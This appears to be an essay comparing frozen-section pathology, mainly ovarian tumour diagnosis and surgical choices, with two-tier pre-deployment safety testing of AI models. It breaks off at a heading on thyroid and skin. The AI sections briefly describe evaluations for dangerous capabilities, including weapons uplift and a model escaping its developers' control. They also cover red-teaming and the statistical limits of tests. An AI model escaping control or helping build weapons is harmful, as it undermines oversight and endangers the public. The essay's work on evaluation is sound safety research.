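# Two-tier safety screening of AI models, and what frozen section pathology teaches about it

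## What is a frozen section, and why compare it with testing an AI model?

A frozen section is a slice of tissue that a pathologist freezes, cuts, stains and examines under a microscope while the patient is still on the operating table. Surgeons ask for one when the next step of an operation depends on what they have just removed. Suppose a surgeon has taken a mass out of a woman's ovary and has to decide within minutes whether to close the wound or also remove the other ovary, the womb and some lymph nodes. Further surgery would harm her needlessly if the mass is benign, but stopping may mean a second operation if it is malignant. The final diagnosis comes from a better slide, the permanent section, but usually not before the next day.

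Companies that build AI models face much the same decision each time they finish one. Fast automated tests can indicate whether a model seems able to do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Slower tests, with experts or with volunteers in a trial, give a better answer, but the company may want to release the model before they finish. Surgeons and pathologists have spent more than a century working out how far to trust a quick answer and what to do when it is unclear, while AI developers have had a few years.

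### From the operating table to the microscope

Before frozen sections, surgeons who were unsure whether a lump was malignant cut widely. *Microscopical Examination of Tissues during Operation*, a 1907 article, records the general feeling that it was better to do too much for a benign lump than too little for a malignant one. Some surgeons disliked operating so widely when cancer was only a possibility, so they cut out a portion of the lump, sent the patient back to bed, and operated again if the microscope showed cancer.

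In January 1905, William Mayo, a surgeon at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, told his new chief pathologist, Louis Wilson, that he wanted a diagnosis during a patient's first operation. Wilson put a specimen on the hospital window ledge, where the winter air froze it, then sliced and dyed it. By April he could give surgeons a diagnosis within five minutes, according to the Mayo Clinic's *Frozen section technique revolutionizes surgery* (2022). In a paper that December, he reported a time of a minute and a half for a large share of cases, as Lee, Bharani and Agarwal (2026) recount in *Dr. Louis B. Wilson Integrated Optics, Firearms, and Pathology to Advance Medicine*. Jaafar (2006), in *Intra-Operative Frozen Section Consultation*, dates the first attempt to diagnose from frozen tissue to 1818, but after Wilson's work, surgeons began pausing operations to wait for the pathologist.

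In the modern procedure, the pathologist first inspects the specimen with the naked eye, cuts into it if it is large, and picks the piece or pieces most likely to show the disease. A technician sets each piece in a gel and freezes it in a cryostat, a cabinet at −20 to −30 °C with a slicing machine inside. Freezing makes the tissue hard enough to cut into slices 5 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre thick. The next step is staining, for which *Nodal frozen section + elective neck dissection*, a study of surgery for mouth cancer, gives one hospital's timings: a minute in haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue, a dip in acid alcohol, two minutes under tap water, then a drop of eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. Two pathologists there read the slides and telephoned the surgeon, on average 20 minutes after the start.

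Twenty minutes is also the usual limit elsewhere. The College of American Pathologists' *How to Not Freeze on a Frozen*, a page of advice for newly qualified pathologists, measures the time from the specimen's arrival to the report. Jaafar cites a study of 700 laboratories in which 90% of frozen blocks were completed within that time. Making the slide takes five to ten of those minutes, so the pathologist has little time to look and think.

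Freezing damages the tissue in ways that matter for the diagnosis. Ice crystals swell some nuclei but not others, and they leave holes that look like fat droplets. Drying smudges the material inside the nucleus and blurs the edges of cells. *Deep learning-enabled realistic virtual histology with ultraviolet photoacoustic remote sensing microscopy* describes these effects while arguing for a rival imaging method, but pathologists report them too. *A Comparative Analysis of Optimal Cutting Temperature (OCT) Compound and Water* reports extensive freezing damage in 38% of sections embedded in the standard gel and 31% of those embedded in water. Some of the damage looks like disease. Jaafar lists a fourfold variation in the size of nuclei among the signs of pancreatic cancer, and ice also makes nuclei vary in size.

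For the permanent section, a technician soaks the tissue in formalin, which preserves its structure, and embeds it in wax. Wax holds the tissue firmly without ice, so the slices can be thinner and the cells keep their shape, which gives the pathologist a clearer picture. The laboratory also has time to sample more of the tumour and to apply special stains that pick out particular proteins. Jaafar gives the example of an ovarian teratoma, a tumour of mixed tissues. Even if the frozen section is benign, the pathologist cannot rule out a malignant part without sampling the rest.

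Sometimes the quick test should not be done at all. A very small lesion may fit entirely in the frozen block, leaving no undamaged tissue for the permanent section. The Brazilian Society of Pathology, in *Pre and post-analytical guidelines for the microscopic diagnosis of melanoma*, advises against freezing a suspected melanoma because doing so could prevent an accurate diagnosis.

### What the pathologist can answer

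The surgeon rarely needs to know the tumour's exact type, because knowing whether it is benign or malignant is often enough to decide whether to continue. In ovarian surgery the answer can also be "borderline", which has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

A borderline tumour is a recognised class of ovarian tumour whose cells look abnormal and multiply too much but do not invade the surrounding tissue as a cancer's do. *Frozen Section in the Management of Ovarian and Uterine Tumors* lists confirmation of a suspected borderline tumour among the reasons surgeons ask for a frozen section. In ordinary speech, a borderline result means something different: one that could go either way. A pathologist can be certain that a tumour belongs to the borderline class, and can be unsure about a tumour that later proves benign. More evidence removes the uncertainty but does not change the tumour's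 class. The two senses overlap in practice because the diagnosis requires that no part of the tumour invades, and a few frozen slices leave most of a large mass unexamined. "Grey zone" is a better term for results that support neither a benign nor a malignant reading.

Pathologists can also defer, which means giving no diagnosis until the permanent section is ready. *An audit of intraoperative frozen section in Johor*, which covered a Malaysian service from 1999 to 2002, found deferrals in 4.65% of 215 specimens. *Intraoperative frozen section consultation*, by Aijaz, Muzaffar and colleagues, found 37 deferrals among 1,031 frozen sections (about 3.6%) at a hospital in Karachi. The College of American Pathologists advises a pathologist who is unsure and has no colleague at hand to "be conservative" or defer. Its reason is that a patient can come back for a second procedure, but nobody can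 reverse an unnecessary one.

### How to score a quick test

We judge a quick test by comparing it with a reference standard, the best available answer. For the frozen section, that is the permanent section. The numbers below are invented and describe 1,000 masses, of which 200 are cancers.

| | Cancer on permanent section | No cancer on permanent section | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen section read as malignant | 180 | 40 | 220 |
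| Frozen section read as benign | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the test catches, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless masses that it clears, here 760 of 800, or 95%. A surgeon who receives a report of "malignant" during an operation needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the chance that the report is right. Here it is 180 of 220, or 82%. The negative predictive value, the chance that a report of "benign" is right, is 760 of 780, or 97%.

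Predictive values depend on the base rate, the share of cases that have the disease in the first place. Let the same pathologist, with the same sensitivity and specificity, work where only 20 masses in 1,000 are cancers. The test now catches 18 of them and raises a false alarm on 49 of the 980 harmless masses. A report of "malignant" is right 18 times in 67, or 27%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

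*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) claims that sensitivity and specificity do not inform clinical decisions, and that researchers favour them partly because they are easier to measure. The first claim is too strong when the base rate is known, because Bayes' theorem can then convert sensitivity and specificity into predictive values. The criticism is fair when the base rate is unknown, and nobody has a settled figure for the share of new AI models that are dangerous.

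The table has no row for deferrals, and laboratories differ in how they count them. Aijaz and colleagues reported 94.66% agreement with deferred cases included in the denominator; without them, the figure would be 98.2%. The error rates in *An audit of intraoperative frozen section in Johor* can be reproduced only with a denominator of 205 specimens, which excludes the ten deferrals. Excluding deferrals can make a test look more accurate because its readers declined the hard cases.

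### Testing an AI model before release

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model before its developer makes it available to others. Much of it tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, break into computer systems, or escape the control of the people running the model. Other tests check whether the model's safeguards hold when a user tries to trick it into helping, and how it behaves when it works on its own.

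Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the main methods of safety testing. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. Uplift studies measure whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observes in the article that developers have implicitly relied on low benchmark scores as evidence that their models are safe. It is reasonable to infer that a model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to be much use to a bioweapons maker. But a model that passes may or may not be dangerous, and finding out takes a harder test.

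In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, covers such tests, ranging from comparisons of benchmark scores to simulations of a realistic threat. The quick tests are now routine. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has results from 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. One benchmark, covering 54 models, gives the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards against chemical misuse.

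The slow tests are hard to speed up because much of the work involves people. In an uplift study, researchers have to recruit volunteers, give only some of them the model, let them all work at the task, and mark the results. If the task is laboratory biology, they also have to wait for cells to grow. The process can take weeks or months, no matter how fast the model answers.

Sample size adds to the wait. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that, given a harm rate, a sample size and a standard of evidence, one can compute whether an evaluation supports a claim of safety. By a standard calculation, if a model behaves well in 300 independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A computer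 can run that many prompts, but recruiting 30,000 volunteers for each new model is impractical.

New models arrive quickly. Gray Swan's reports on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon are dated 17 and 18 November 2026. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which does such testing itself, thinks this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its public release. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring developers to test each new version for a minimum period before using it internally for anything else. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that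 involve many agents working together or very long tasks, are hard to bring out in short tests. Ten days is plenty of time for benchmarks but not much for a trial with volunteers.

### How the parts correspond

In this comparison, the model corresponds to the tissue. The frozen section corresponds to a quick screen, such as a run of benchmarks or an activation probe, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. The permanent section corresponds to the full evaluation. A surgeon's default response to an unclear mass corresponds to a release rule, which sets what the developer does with a model whose quick-screen result is inconclusive. Some developers' policies already contain parts of such a rule.

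Both senses of "borderline" also apply to AI models. One model's score may be unclear because the test was too crude, and a full evaluation can resolve that. Another model may give an amateur real but modest help, and even the most careful evaluation will only confirm this. The developer then has to decide how much help is too much, which further testing cannot settle. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats danger as a scale and uses "test sensitivity" for the rate at which tests detect that a system has reached a given level on it. Someone has to choose which level counts as dangerous before filling in a table like the one above.

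Jaafar advises surgeons not to request a frozen section if the result will not change the operation. The same advice applies to a quick safety screen of an AI model if the result could not change the decision to release it.

No published work appears to compare frozen sections with the safety testing of AI models. The closest work draws on other parts of medicine. *Model Medicine* (2026) proposes a clinical framework for diagnosing and treating AI models, and notes that a model, unlike a patient, can be copied. A quick screen of a model therefore need not use up the specimen, as freezing a tiny lesion does. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares today's evaluations with early drug trials, in which regulators treated a lack of observed harm in small samples as evidence of safety until failures such as thalidomide led to stricter trials.

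Pathology has a closer parallel to the two tiers, although in this case the AI reads the slides. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) simulated a system that scores frozen-section slides and exempts those below a cut-off from immediate review. The study set the cut-off using one hospital's cases and applied it unchanged to other hospitals' cases. It measured the negative predictive value among the exempted cases and coverage, the share of all cases that the system exempted. Coverage matters because a screen that sends nearly every case to the slow test may be very safe but save almost no time.

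The comparison between frozen sections and AI testing is an analogy, so it needs to be tested against evidence. It would hold up best if quick screens agreed with full evaluations at the extremes and erred mainly in between, and if developers checked enough quick results against full evaluations to know where the quick ones become unreliable.

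## How reliable is a frozen section, and on which cases does it go wrong?

Frozen sections of ovarian tumours fit that pattern closely. *Factors Influencing the Discordancy Between Intraoperative Frozen Sections and Final Paraffin Pathologies* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) compared the frozen and permanent diagnoses of 903 tumours from one large hospital in Taiwan. The pathologists examined at least two frozen sections of each tumour and reported it as benign, borderline or malignant.

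| Frozen section reading | Benign on permanent section | Borderline on permanent section | Malignant on permanent section | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 234 | 26 | 9 | 269 |
| Borderline | 2 | 123 | 51 | 176 |
| Malignant | 0 | 1 | 455 | 456 |
| Undetermined | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 237 | 150 | 516 | 903 |

The two diagnoses agreed in 812 cases (89.9%), but the risk of error depended heavily on the frozen section reading. A "malignant" reading was right in 455 of 456 cases, a "benign" reading in 234 of 269 (87%), and a "borderline" reading in only 123 of 176 (70%). In 51 of the 53 cases wrongly read as "borderline", the final diagnosis was cancer.

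Calculating accuracy separately for each class does not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues report 91.1% accuracy for borderline tumours, which is higher than the overall figure even though "borderline" was the least trustworthy reading. The figure is high because it also counts as correct 700 other tumours that the pathologists rightly did not call borderline.

In 86 of the 89 disagreements, the frozen section reading was too mild. But the pathologists called only 9 of the 516 cancers benign, and another 51 borderline. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to pathologists' caution in reporting. A "borderline" reading names a class of tumour, as the previous section explained, but three in ten of these readings turned out to be cancers, so a surgeon has good reason to treat it as a grey zone too.

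Other hospitals have found similar results. *Ovarian intraoperative consultation* (Felicelli, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.2% accuracy over 657 cases at an American centre. Sensitivity was 98.7% for benign tumours, 88.5% for borderline ones and 87.1% for cancers. A Cochrane review that pooled earlier studies also found that false alarms are rare and missed cancers are more common.

### Why mucinous tumours cause trouble

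Most of the cancers missed in Taiwan were either mucinous, with cells that make mucus, or endometrioid, with cells that resemble the lining of the womb. Pathologists missed 24 of 39 mucinous cancers and 21 of 113 endometrioid cancers, but only 4 of 127 serous cancers and 4 of 166 clear cell cancers. Mucinous tumours made up less than 8% of the cancers but 39% of those missed.

A mucinous tumour can be benign in one place and malignant a few centimetres away. Roy and McGregor (2025) add in *Ovarian Mucinous Neoplasms* that its appearance to the naked eye often does not match what the microscope shows, so a pathologist has little guidance in choosing which piece to freeze. The tumours are also large, with a median width of 15 cm among the 180 that Shao, Wang and Liu studied at a hospital in Tianjin for *Factors Affecting the Diagnostic Discordance Between Frozen and Permanent Sections*. A round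 mass that wide has a volume of nearly 1.8 litres, and the pathologist judges it from a few slices about a hundredth of a millimetre thick. Pathologists in Tianjin read 8 of 25 mucinous cancers as borderline. In all eight, the frozen pieces came from parts of the tumour that the cancer had not invaded.

If cancer occupies a tenth of a tumour and the pathologist takes pieces at random, the chance that *n* pieces all miss it is 0.9ⁿ, which is 81% for two pieces, 59% for five and 12% for twenty. Pathologists do better than chance when they can see a suspicious area, such as a thick wall or a solid lump. The risk of missing the cancer still helps explain why "malignant" readings are so much more reliable than the others. One slide that shows invasion is enough to establish cancer, but when a slide shows none, there may still be cancer elsewhere in the tumour.

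Borderline mucinous tumours are also difficult to diagnose from a frozen section, because the World Health Organization's criteria require abnormal growth to cover more than 10% of the tumour, and nobody can measure that share from two slices. Hashmi, Naz and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of intraoperative frozen section for the evaluation of ovarian neoplasms*, describe a tumour in Karachi that looked benign on the frozen section but exceeded the 10% threshold once the laboratory had sampled more of it. In two cases in Taiwan, the frozen slices showed borderline features, but these covered less than 10% of the whole tumour, so the final diagnosis was benign.

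The effect of size itself is less clear. In the Tianjin study, tumours wider than 13 cm had almost four times the odds of being read as too mild. Shen and colleagues used a cut-off of 10 cm and found no effect of size among their cancers. The Tianjin study looked only at mucinous tumours, so size may matter mainly when a tumour varies from place to place. A large tumour that looks the same throughout should be no harder to sample than a small one.

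### Sampling, interpretation and freezing

A sampling error means missing the diseased part of a specimen, and an interpretation error means the pathologist misreads disease that is on the slide. Freezing artefact, the damage that ice does to tissue, can ruin a slide or cause an interpretation error.

Albright, Isaacson and Robinson (2026), in *Discrepancies with Final Diagnosis in Head and Neck Intraoperative Frozen Section*, reviewed 1,844 head and neck cases at the University of Iowa and found 48 errors serious enough to have altered the surgery. About half did not come from reading the slide. In 14 cases, staff had frozen the wrong piece of tissue, and in nine they had frozen the right piece but had not cut deep enough into the block to reach the disease. Pathologists misread the slide in 23 cases. The other two errors were technical: a cartilage tumour that looked like mucus on the frozen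 slide, and a misunderstanding about the ink that marks a specimen's edges.

The split was similar in *Five-year review of intraoperative pathology consultation in a single institution* (2021), where sampling accounted for 52% of the frozen section errors and misinterpretation for 42%.

Sampling errors and interpretation errors need different remedies. Examining more slices reduces sampling error but does much less to help a pathologist who cannot interpret what is already on the slide. According to ecancer's *When should a surgeon stop cutting?*, the University of Colorado Hospital began freezing several samples of each gynaecological cancer after finding that poor samples caused most of its discrepancies in those cases.

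A specialist might help with that, but the evidence is mixed. Dehan, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns of Major Frozen Section Interpretation Error*, examined 34 major misreadings from a series of 6,910 frozen sections. Pathologists working outside their own specialty had made 82% of them, but this suggests a higher error rate only if they read less than 82% of the slides. Zaiem, Deirawan and colleagues, in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Frozen Section Diagnosis in Ovarian Tumors*, had gynaecological and general pathologists re-examine the discrepant cases from a series of 618. The two groups' discrepancies were statistically similar. Agreement among the groups and the final diagnosis was only slight, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Low agreement is expected in cases that had already gone wrong once, but it does suggest that a second opinion will not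 always settle a hard case.

### Other organs

Ovarian tumours are among the harder specimens. The American Society for Clinical Pathology's summary *A Quantitative and Qualitative Assessment of Frozen Section Diagnosis Accuracy* covers 3,675 frozen section diagnoses across many organs. The final diagnosis contradicted 2.7% of them, and pathologists deferred 3.1%. The rate of contradiction was highest for pancreas, lymph node and gynaecological specimens.

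Errors in these organs tend to have different causes. Gynaecological specimens accounted for 81% of the errors in which the pathologist had frozen the wrong piece. Lymph nodes accounted for about half of the errors in which the disease lay deeper in the frozen block than the slices examined. A lymph node is small enough to freeze whole, but a cancer that has only just spread there may be so small that the first few slices miss it.

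Pathologists deferred most often on specimens from muscle and bone, the breast, and the liver and bile ducts. Breast specimens also had one of the lowest error rates, perhaps because pathologists declined to answer when a specimen was unclear, although the figures alone cannot prove that.

The *Five-year review* series is much larger, with 19,145 consultations, and its results look much better. Only 71 frozen section readings were discordant, and pathologists deferred 37 cases, or 0.2%. These figures don't establish that this hospital's pathologists were several times more accurate, because a hospital's overall rate depends on what its surgeons send and what its reviewers count as an error. Albright and colleagues call an error major if it would have changed the operation. Zaiem and colleagues counted 33 major discrepancies, of which only three had consequences for the patient. One patient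 had an unnecessary procedure, and doctors advised the other two to return for a second operation.

The concordance rate also depends on how it is averaged. The *12th National Data Report* of Ireland's National Histopathology QI Programme gives 96.8% for all sites in 2024, but this figure appears to weight each hospital equally, so that one with six cases counts as much as one with 533. Pooling the cases gives about 1,114 agreements in 1,130, or 98.6%.

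### What a "benign" reading is worth

In the Taiwan series, 57% of the tumours were cancers, well above the 20 to 30% that Shen and colleagues give as normal for ovarian tumours. This base rate affects how far a surgeon can trust a "benign" reading, as a comparison with two other hospitals shows. *Accuracy of intraoperative frozen section in the diagnosis of ovarian neoplasms* (Maheshwari, Gupta and colleagues, 2006) reported on a cancer centre in Mumbai, and Hashmi and colleagues reported on a general hospital in Karachi.

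| Series | Share of tumours that were cancers | "Benign" readings | Of these, benign on permanent section | Of these, malignant on permanent section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 57% | 269 | 234 (87%) | 9 (3.3%) |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | 44% | 114 | 107 (94%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Hashmi and colleagues | 20% | 108 | 107 (99%) | 0 |

The base rate can account for the whole gap between Taiwan and Karachi. Pathologists in Taiwan gave a "benign" reading to 98.7% of benign tumours, 17.3% of borderline ones and 1.7% of cancers. With Karachi's mix of cases, those rates would make a "benign" reading right 99% of the time, which is what Hashmi and colleagues found. The pathologists in Karachi may still have been better, or had easier cases, since 45 of their 107 benign specimens were not tumours but cysts, abscesses and the like. For Mumbai's mix, the same calculation gives 97%, somewhat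 above the actual 94%, so either something else affected the results there or the difference is chance in a small series.

The reliability of a "malignant" reading depends much less on the base rate, because false alarms are so rare. In the previous section's invented example, with a specificity of 95%, only 27% of "malignant" reports were correct when 2% of masses were cancers. The pathologists in Taiwan raised one false alarm among 387 tumours that were not cancers. At the same 2% base rate, their "malignant" readings would still be right about 87% of the time, though this estimate could be well off because it rests on a single false alarm.

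A hospital therefore cannot assume that another hospital's figure for the reliability of a "benign" reading applies to its own patients. It needs to know how common cancer is among those patients and whether its pathologists make errors at a similar rate.

### Foreseeing the hard cases

Many of these errors are predictable before the pathologist looks at the slide. Among the women in Taiwan, the frozen section missed 42 of 242 cancers before menopause (17%) and 19 of 274 after it (7%). Tumours with many cysts on ultrasound had about twice the odds of being misread. The odds were about two-thirds lower when there was fluid in the abdomen, which tends to accompany advanced disease. Shen and colleagues recommend freezing more samples from multicystic tumours in premenopausal women, and *Intraoperative cytologic evaluation for ovarian tumors* uses the same factors in what it calls a risk-based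 approach.

These factors are of limited use during an operation because they come from tumours that turned out to be cancers, and the surgeon does not yet know whether the tumour is one. Among borderline tumours, Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between correct and incorrect readings in any clinical factor known before the operation. They also did not test the factors on new patients. The evidence on tumour type is stronger because several hospitals have found the same thing. *Diagnostic discordance in intraoperative frozen section diagnosis of ovarian tumors* reviewed 871 cases at a Japanese cancer centre, and most of the discordant cases were mucinous borderline tumours, mucinous cancers or low-grade serous cancers.

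Surgeons should also put less trust in a "benign" reading when the tumour is mucinous. Of 82 mucinous tumours that the Tianjin pathologists called benign, 62 (76%) were benign and the other 20 were borderline, not cancer. In Taiwan, 87% of "benign" readings across all tumours were right, even though cancers were far more common there.

Pathologists know not to rely on a frozen section for some specimens. Papillary thyroid cancer is especially prone to freezing artefact, and the features of the nucleus that identify it may not show on a frozen slide. Diagnosing other thyroid tumours can require examining the entire capsule around them, which is impractical during an operation. Albright and colleagues advise pathologists to discuss such cases with the surgeon and defer if possible. In Mumbai, the seven tumours on which pathologists could give no opinion were either dead tissue or cysts that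 had lost their lining, so greater skill at the microscope would not have helped.

A grey zone can therefore include a range of results, such as a "borderline" reading on any ovarian tumour. It can also include the kinds of case on which the quick test has a poor record, such as large mucinous tumours, where even a clear "benign" deserves caution. An AI developer could list such cases for its own quick screen. For example, if short tests tend to miss dangers that appear only in very long tasks, a model built for such tasks could go to full evaluation whatever its score.

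Most of the cases on such a list will be ones that the quick test would have got right. Pathologists in Taiwan made more errors with patients who had not reached menopause, but they still recognised 200 of the 242 cancers in that group. A list that is too broad would send nearly everything to the slow test.

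## What do surgeons do when the quick answer is unclear?

If the pathologist reports "borderline", the surgeon can remove only the mass and wait for the permanent section, or carry out full cancer staging at once. In *Intraoperative frozen section analysis for the diagnosis of early stage ovarian cancer*, Ratnavelu, Brown and colleagues (2016) describe the clinical team and the patient choosing between these options together before the operation. The patient will be unconscious when the result arrives, so nobody can ask her then.

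Staging is a search for cancer that has spread too little for the surgeon to see. For the riskier types of early ovarian cancer, the European Society of Gynaecological Oncology's *Ovarian Cancer Pocket Guidelines* (2024) call for removing the womb, both ovaries and tubes, the omentum (a sheet of fat in front of the bowel) and the lymph nodes of the pelvis and along the aorta. The surgeon also takes biopsies from the lining of the abdomen. According to Ratnavelu and colleagues, staging finds hidden spread in about a quarter of ovarian cancers, and women with such spread need chemotherapy.

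A borderline tumour needs less surgery than a cancer. The surgeon still inspects the abdomen, takes biopsies and removes the omentum, but *Borderline ovarian tumours management in the era of fertility sparing surgery* reports that most investigators advise against routinely removing lymph nodes, because affected nodes do not seem to shorten survival. A woman staged for a cancer she does not have may therefore lose her lymph nodes, and perhaps her womb and a healthy ovary, without benefit. The surgery can also cause lymphoedema, a swelling that is often permanent, and injure organs, nerves and blood vessels.

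If the surgeon waits and the mass is cancer, the permanent section will usually show it within days. The woman then faces a second operation, or chemotherapy that full staging might have shown she didn't need.

### Two ways to count a borderline reading

Ratnavelu and colleagues reviewed 38 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. The studies included 11,181 women with suspicious pelvic masses, all of whom had both a frozen and a permanent section. The permanent sections showed 3,200 cancers, 1,055 borderline tumours and 6,926 benign masses. In the median study, 29% of the women had cancer.

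The review calculates accuracy in two ways. Counting a borderline reading as "not cancer" gives a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 99.5%. Counting it as "cancer" raises sensitivity to 96.5% and lowers specificity to 89.5%. The table applies both rules to 1,000 women, of whom 290 have cancer. The first two rows show what would happen without frozen sections and come from simple arithmetic.

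| Rule | Cancers staged at the first operation | Cancers missed at the first operation | Women without cancer who have full staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage everyone | 290 | 0 | 710 |
| Stage no one until the permanent section | 0 | 290 | 0 |
| Stage after a "malignant" reading only | 261 | 29 | 4 |
| Stage after a "malignant" or "borderline" reading | 280 | 10 | 75 |

With either counting rule, the frozen section spares most women an unnecessary procedure. The rules differ only over the 90 or so women with a borderline reading. Staging them all means 19 fewer missed cancers and 71 more overtreated women, or nearly four for each extra cancer caught. These numbers fit the review's separate finding that, on average, 21% of borderline readings proved to be cancer, 73% stayed borderline and 6% were benign. So most of the 71 would have a real borderline tumour, and part of the staging would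 be appropriate for them.

The trade-off between missed cancers and overtreatment depends on the base rate of cancer. Where 23% of the women have cancer, by the review's figures, 77 more are overtreated for 15 fewer missed cancers, or about five to one. Where 36% have cancer, 64 more are overtreated for 23 fewer missed cancers, or less than three to one. Hospitals also differ in how often a borderline reading turns out to be cancer. The share was 29% in the Taiwan series. *Comparison of Frozen Section and Final Pathology Results in Borderline Ovarian Tumors* (Sozen, Baba and colleagues, 2026) reports 12% (11 of 92) at an Istanbul hospital.

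The review has other limits. All 38 studies were done at university hospitals or referral centres, using existing records. The criteria for a borderline tumour vary between countries. Pathologists probably knew the frozen section result when they read the permanent section, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The review's accuracy figures also leave out 169 deferrals, 1.5% of the original cases, in which the pathologist gave no answer.

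Only one of the studies commented on staging in relation to the frozen section, which is a more serious gap. The numbers of missed and overtreated women are projections from the test's accuracy, and surgeons may not have acted on every reading. It is also unclear how much a missed cancer harms the patient in the long run. One trial found that women with complete staging lived longer, but the difference was not statistically significant in a later Cochrane review with ten years of follow-up.

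### Dividing the grey zone

Surgeons don't have to treat all borderline readings the same way. Some pathologists report "at least borderline" when they see features that suggest invasion but do not prove it. *Borderline ovarian tumor frozen section diagnoses with features suspicious of invasive cancer* (De Decker, Jaroch and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of report in 223 women at three Dutch hospitals. Of the 41 women with an "at least borderline" reading, 13 (32%) had cancer, versus 14 of the 182 (7.7%) with a plain borderline reading.

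Staging all 223 women would have caught 27 cancers and overtreated 196 women, about seven for each cancer caught. Staging only the "at least borderline" group would have caught 13 cancers and overtreated 28 women, about two for each cancer caught, but missed the other 14 cancers. The wording was most informative for serous tumours, where the risk rose from 3% to 36%. For mucinous tumours it rose from 10% to 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study left out women whose tumours proved benign, so all these risks are probably a little too high.

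De Decker and colleagues suggest considering full staging after an "at least borderline" reading of a serous tumour, if the woman has agreed beforehand. They also raise the possibility of freezing more tissue before deciding. The three hospitals examined only two or three samples per tumour and did not routinely take more when the reading was suspicious. Extra samples would prolong the operation but might spare some women unnecessary staging.

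### Two meanings of "conservative"

Surgeons call an operation conservative when it spares tissue. *The Evaluation of Intra-Operative Frozen Section Diagnosis Accuracy of Ovarian Tumors* (Muruthapongsatorn, Inploy and colleagues, 2019) uses the word for removing only a cyst, or one ovary and its tube. In safety work, though, a conservative assumption is a pessimistic one. A conservative default is a rule, set in advance, to treat a grey-zone result as the more dangerous possibility until better evidence arrives.

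For an ovarian mass, "conservative" can describe two opposite approaches. Conservative surgery means taking out the mass and waiting, to limit the harm of surgery, while a conservative default means staging the woman as if she had cancer, to guard against the harm of the disease. The College of American Pathologists advises to "be conservative" when unsure because an unnecessary operation can't be reversed, so it is using the surgical sense.

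Published advice on ovarian masses also varies on what to do after an unclear reading. *Adnexal mass* (2020), a statement on masses of the ovary and fallopian tube, considers it reasonable to remove only the mass when there is doubt and the aim is to preserve the ovary, then complete the surgery later if necessary. Cochrane's *Is a 'quick diagnosis' test on an ovarian mass during surgery accurate?*, a summary for the public, notes that surgeons may choose to do more surgery after a borderline reading to reduce the need for a second operation.

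### Age and the wish for children

The choice depends heavily on the patient. All 92 women in the Istanbul study had a borderline reading. Surgeons removed the womb and both ovaries from 51 of the 53 women who were past menopause, but from only 5 of the 39 who were not. Permanent sections later showed cancer in ten of the women who were past menopause and one of the others.

All 11 women with cancer had the larger operation, so none of the 36 who had the smaller one turned out to have cancer. This is encouraging, but 11 cancers are too few to show that the surgeons' judgement was reliable. The surgeons also removed the womb and both ovaries from 45 women whose tumours were only borderline. The study does not show how much the choice of operation depended on age and how much on other signs, such as the look of the tumour.

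In Taiwan, by contrast, frozen sections missed a larger share of cancers in women before menopause. Both findings can be true. Pathologists may miss a smaller share of cancers in older women, but a borderline reading can still be more worrying in an older woman if cancer is much more common at her age.

Some surgeons remove the womb and ovaries whatever the frozen section shows. At the Bangkok hospital that Muruthapongsatorn and colleagues studied, all 15 women with a borderline reading had this operation, and seven of them had cancer. Of the 100 women with a "benign" reading, 61 also had the operation, so surgeons must have based the decision on something other than the frozen section for many of them.

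A woman who wants children has much more to lose. For a serous or seromucinous borderline tumour in one ovary, ESGO's *Fertility-Sparing Treatment* (2024) accepts either removing that ovary and its tube or cutting out only the tumour. After the smaller operation, fertility is better, and the tumour comes back in up to 30% of women, but this does not affect overall survival. The guidelines also advise against routinely removing the remaining ovary once a woman has had her children. *Management of Patients with Epithelial Ovarian Cancer*, a comparison of international guidelines, reports ten-year survival above 90% for borderline tumours.

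Even when the diagnosis is cancer, surgeons do not always have to remove the womb and both ovaries. For young women who want children and whose cancer seems confined to one ovary, ESGO recommends removing only that ovary and its tube, and staging the rest of the abdomen to look for hidden spread. The surgeon can do both during the first operation.

*Balancing Oncologic Safety and Fertility* (Lipartia, Metreveli and colleagues, 2026) describes a 31-year-old woman whose ultrasound suggested a harmless cyst in her right ovary. During the operation, her surgeons suspected a borderline tumour. They took biopsies of both ovaries and a sample of the omentum, and then stopped. The permanent section confirmed a borderline tumour on the right and showed only a corpus luteum cyst, a by-product of ovulation, on the left. She would have lost a healthy ovary if the surgeons had removed both in the first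 operation. In a second operation, they removed the right ovary and tube, the omentum and the appendix.

### Thyroid and skin

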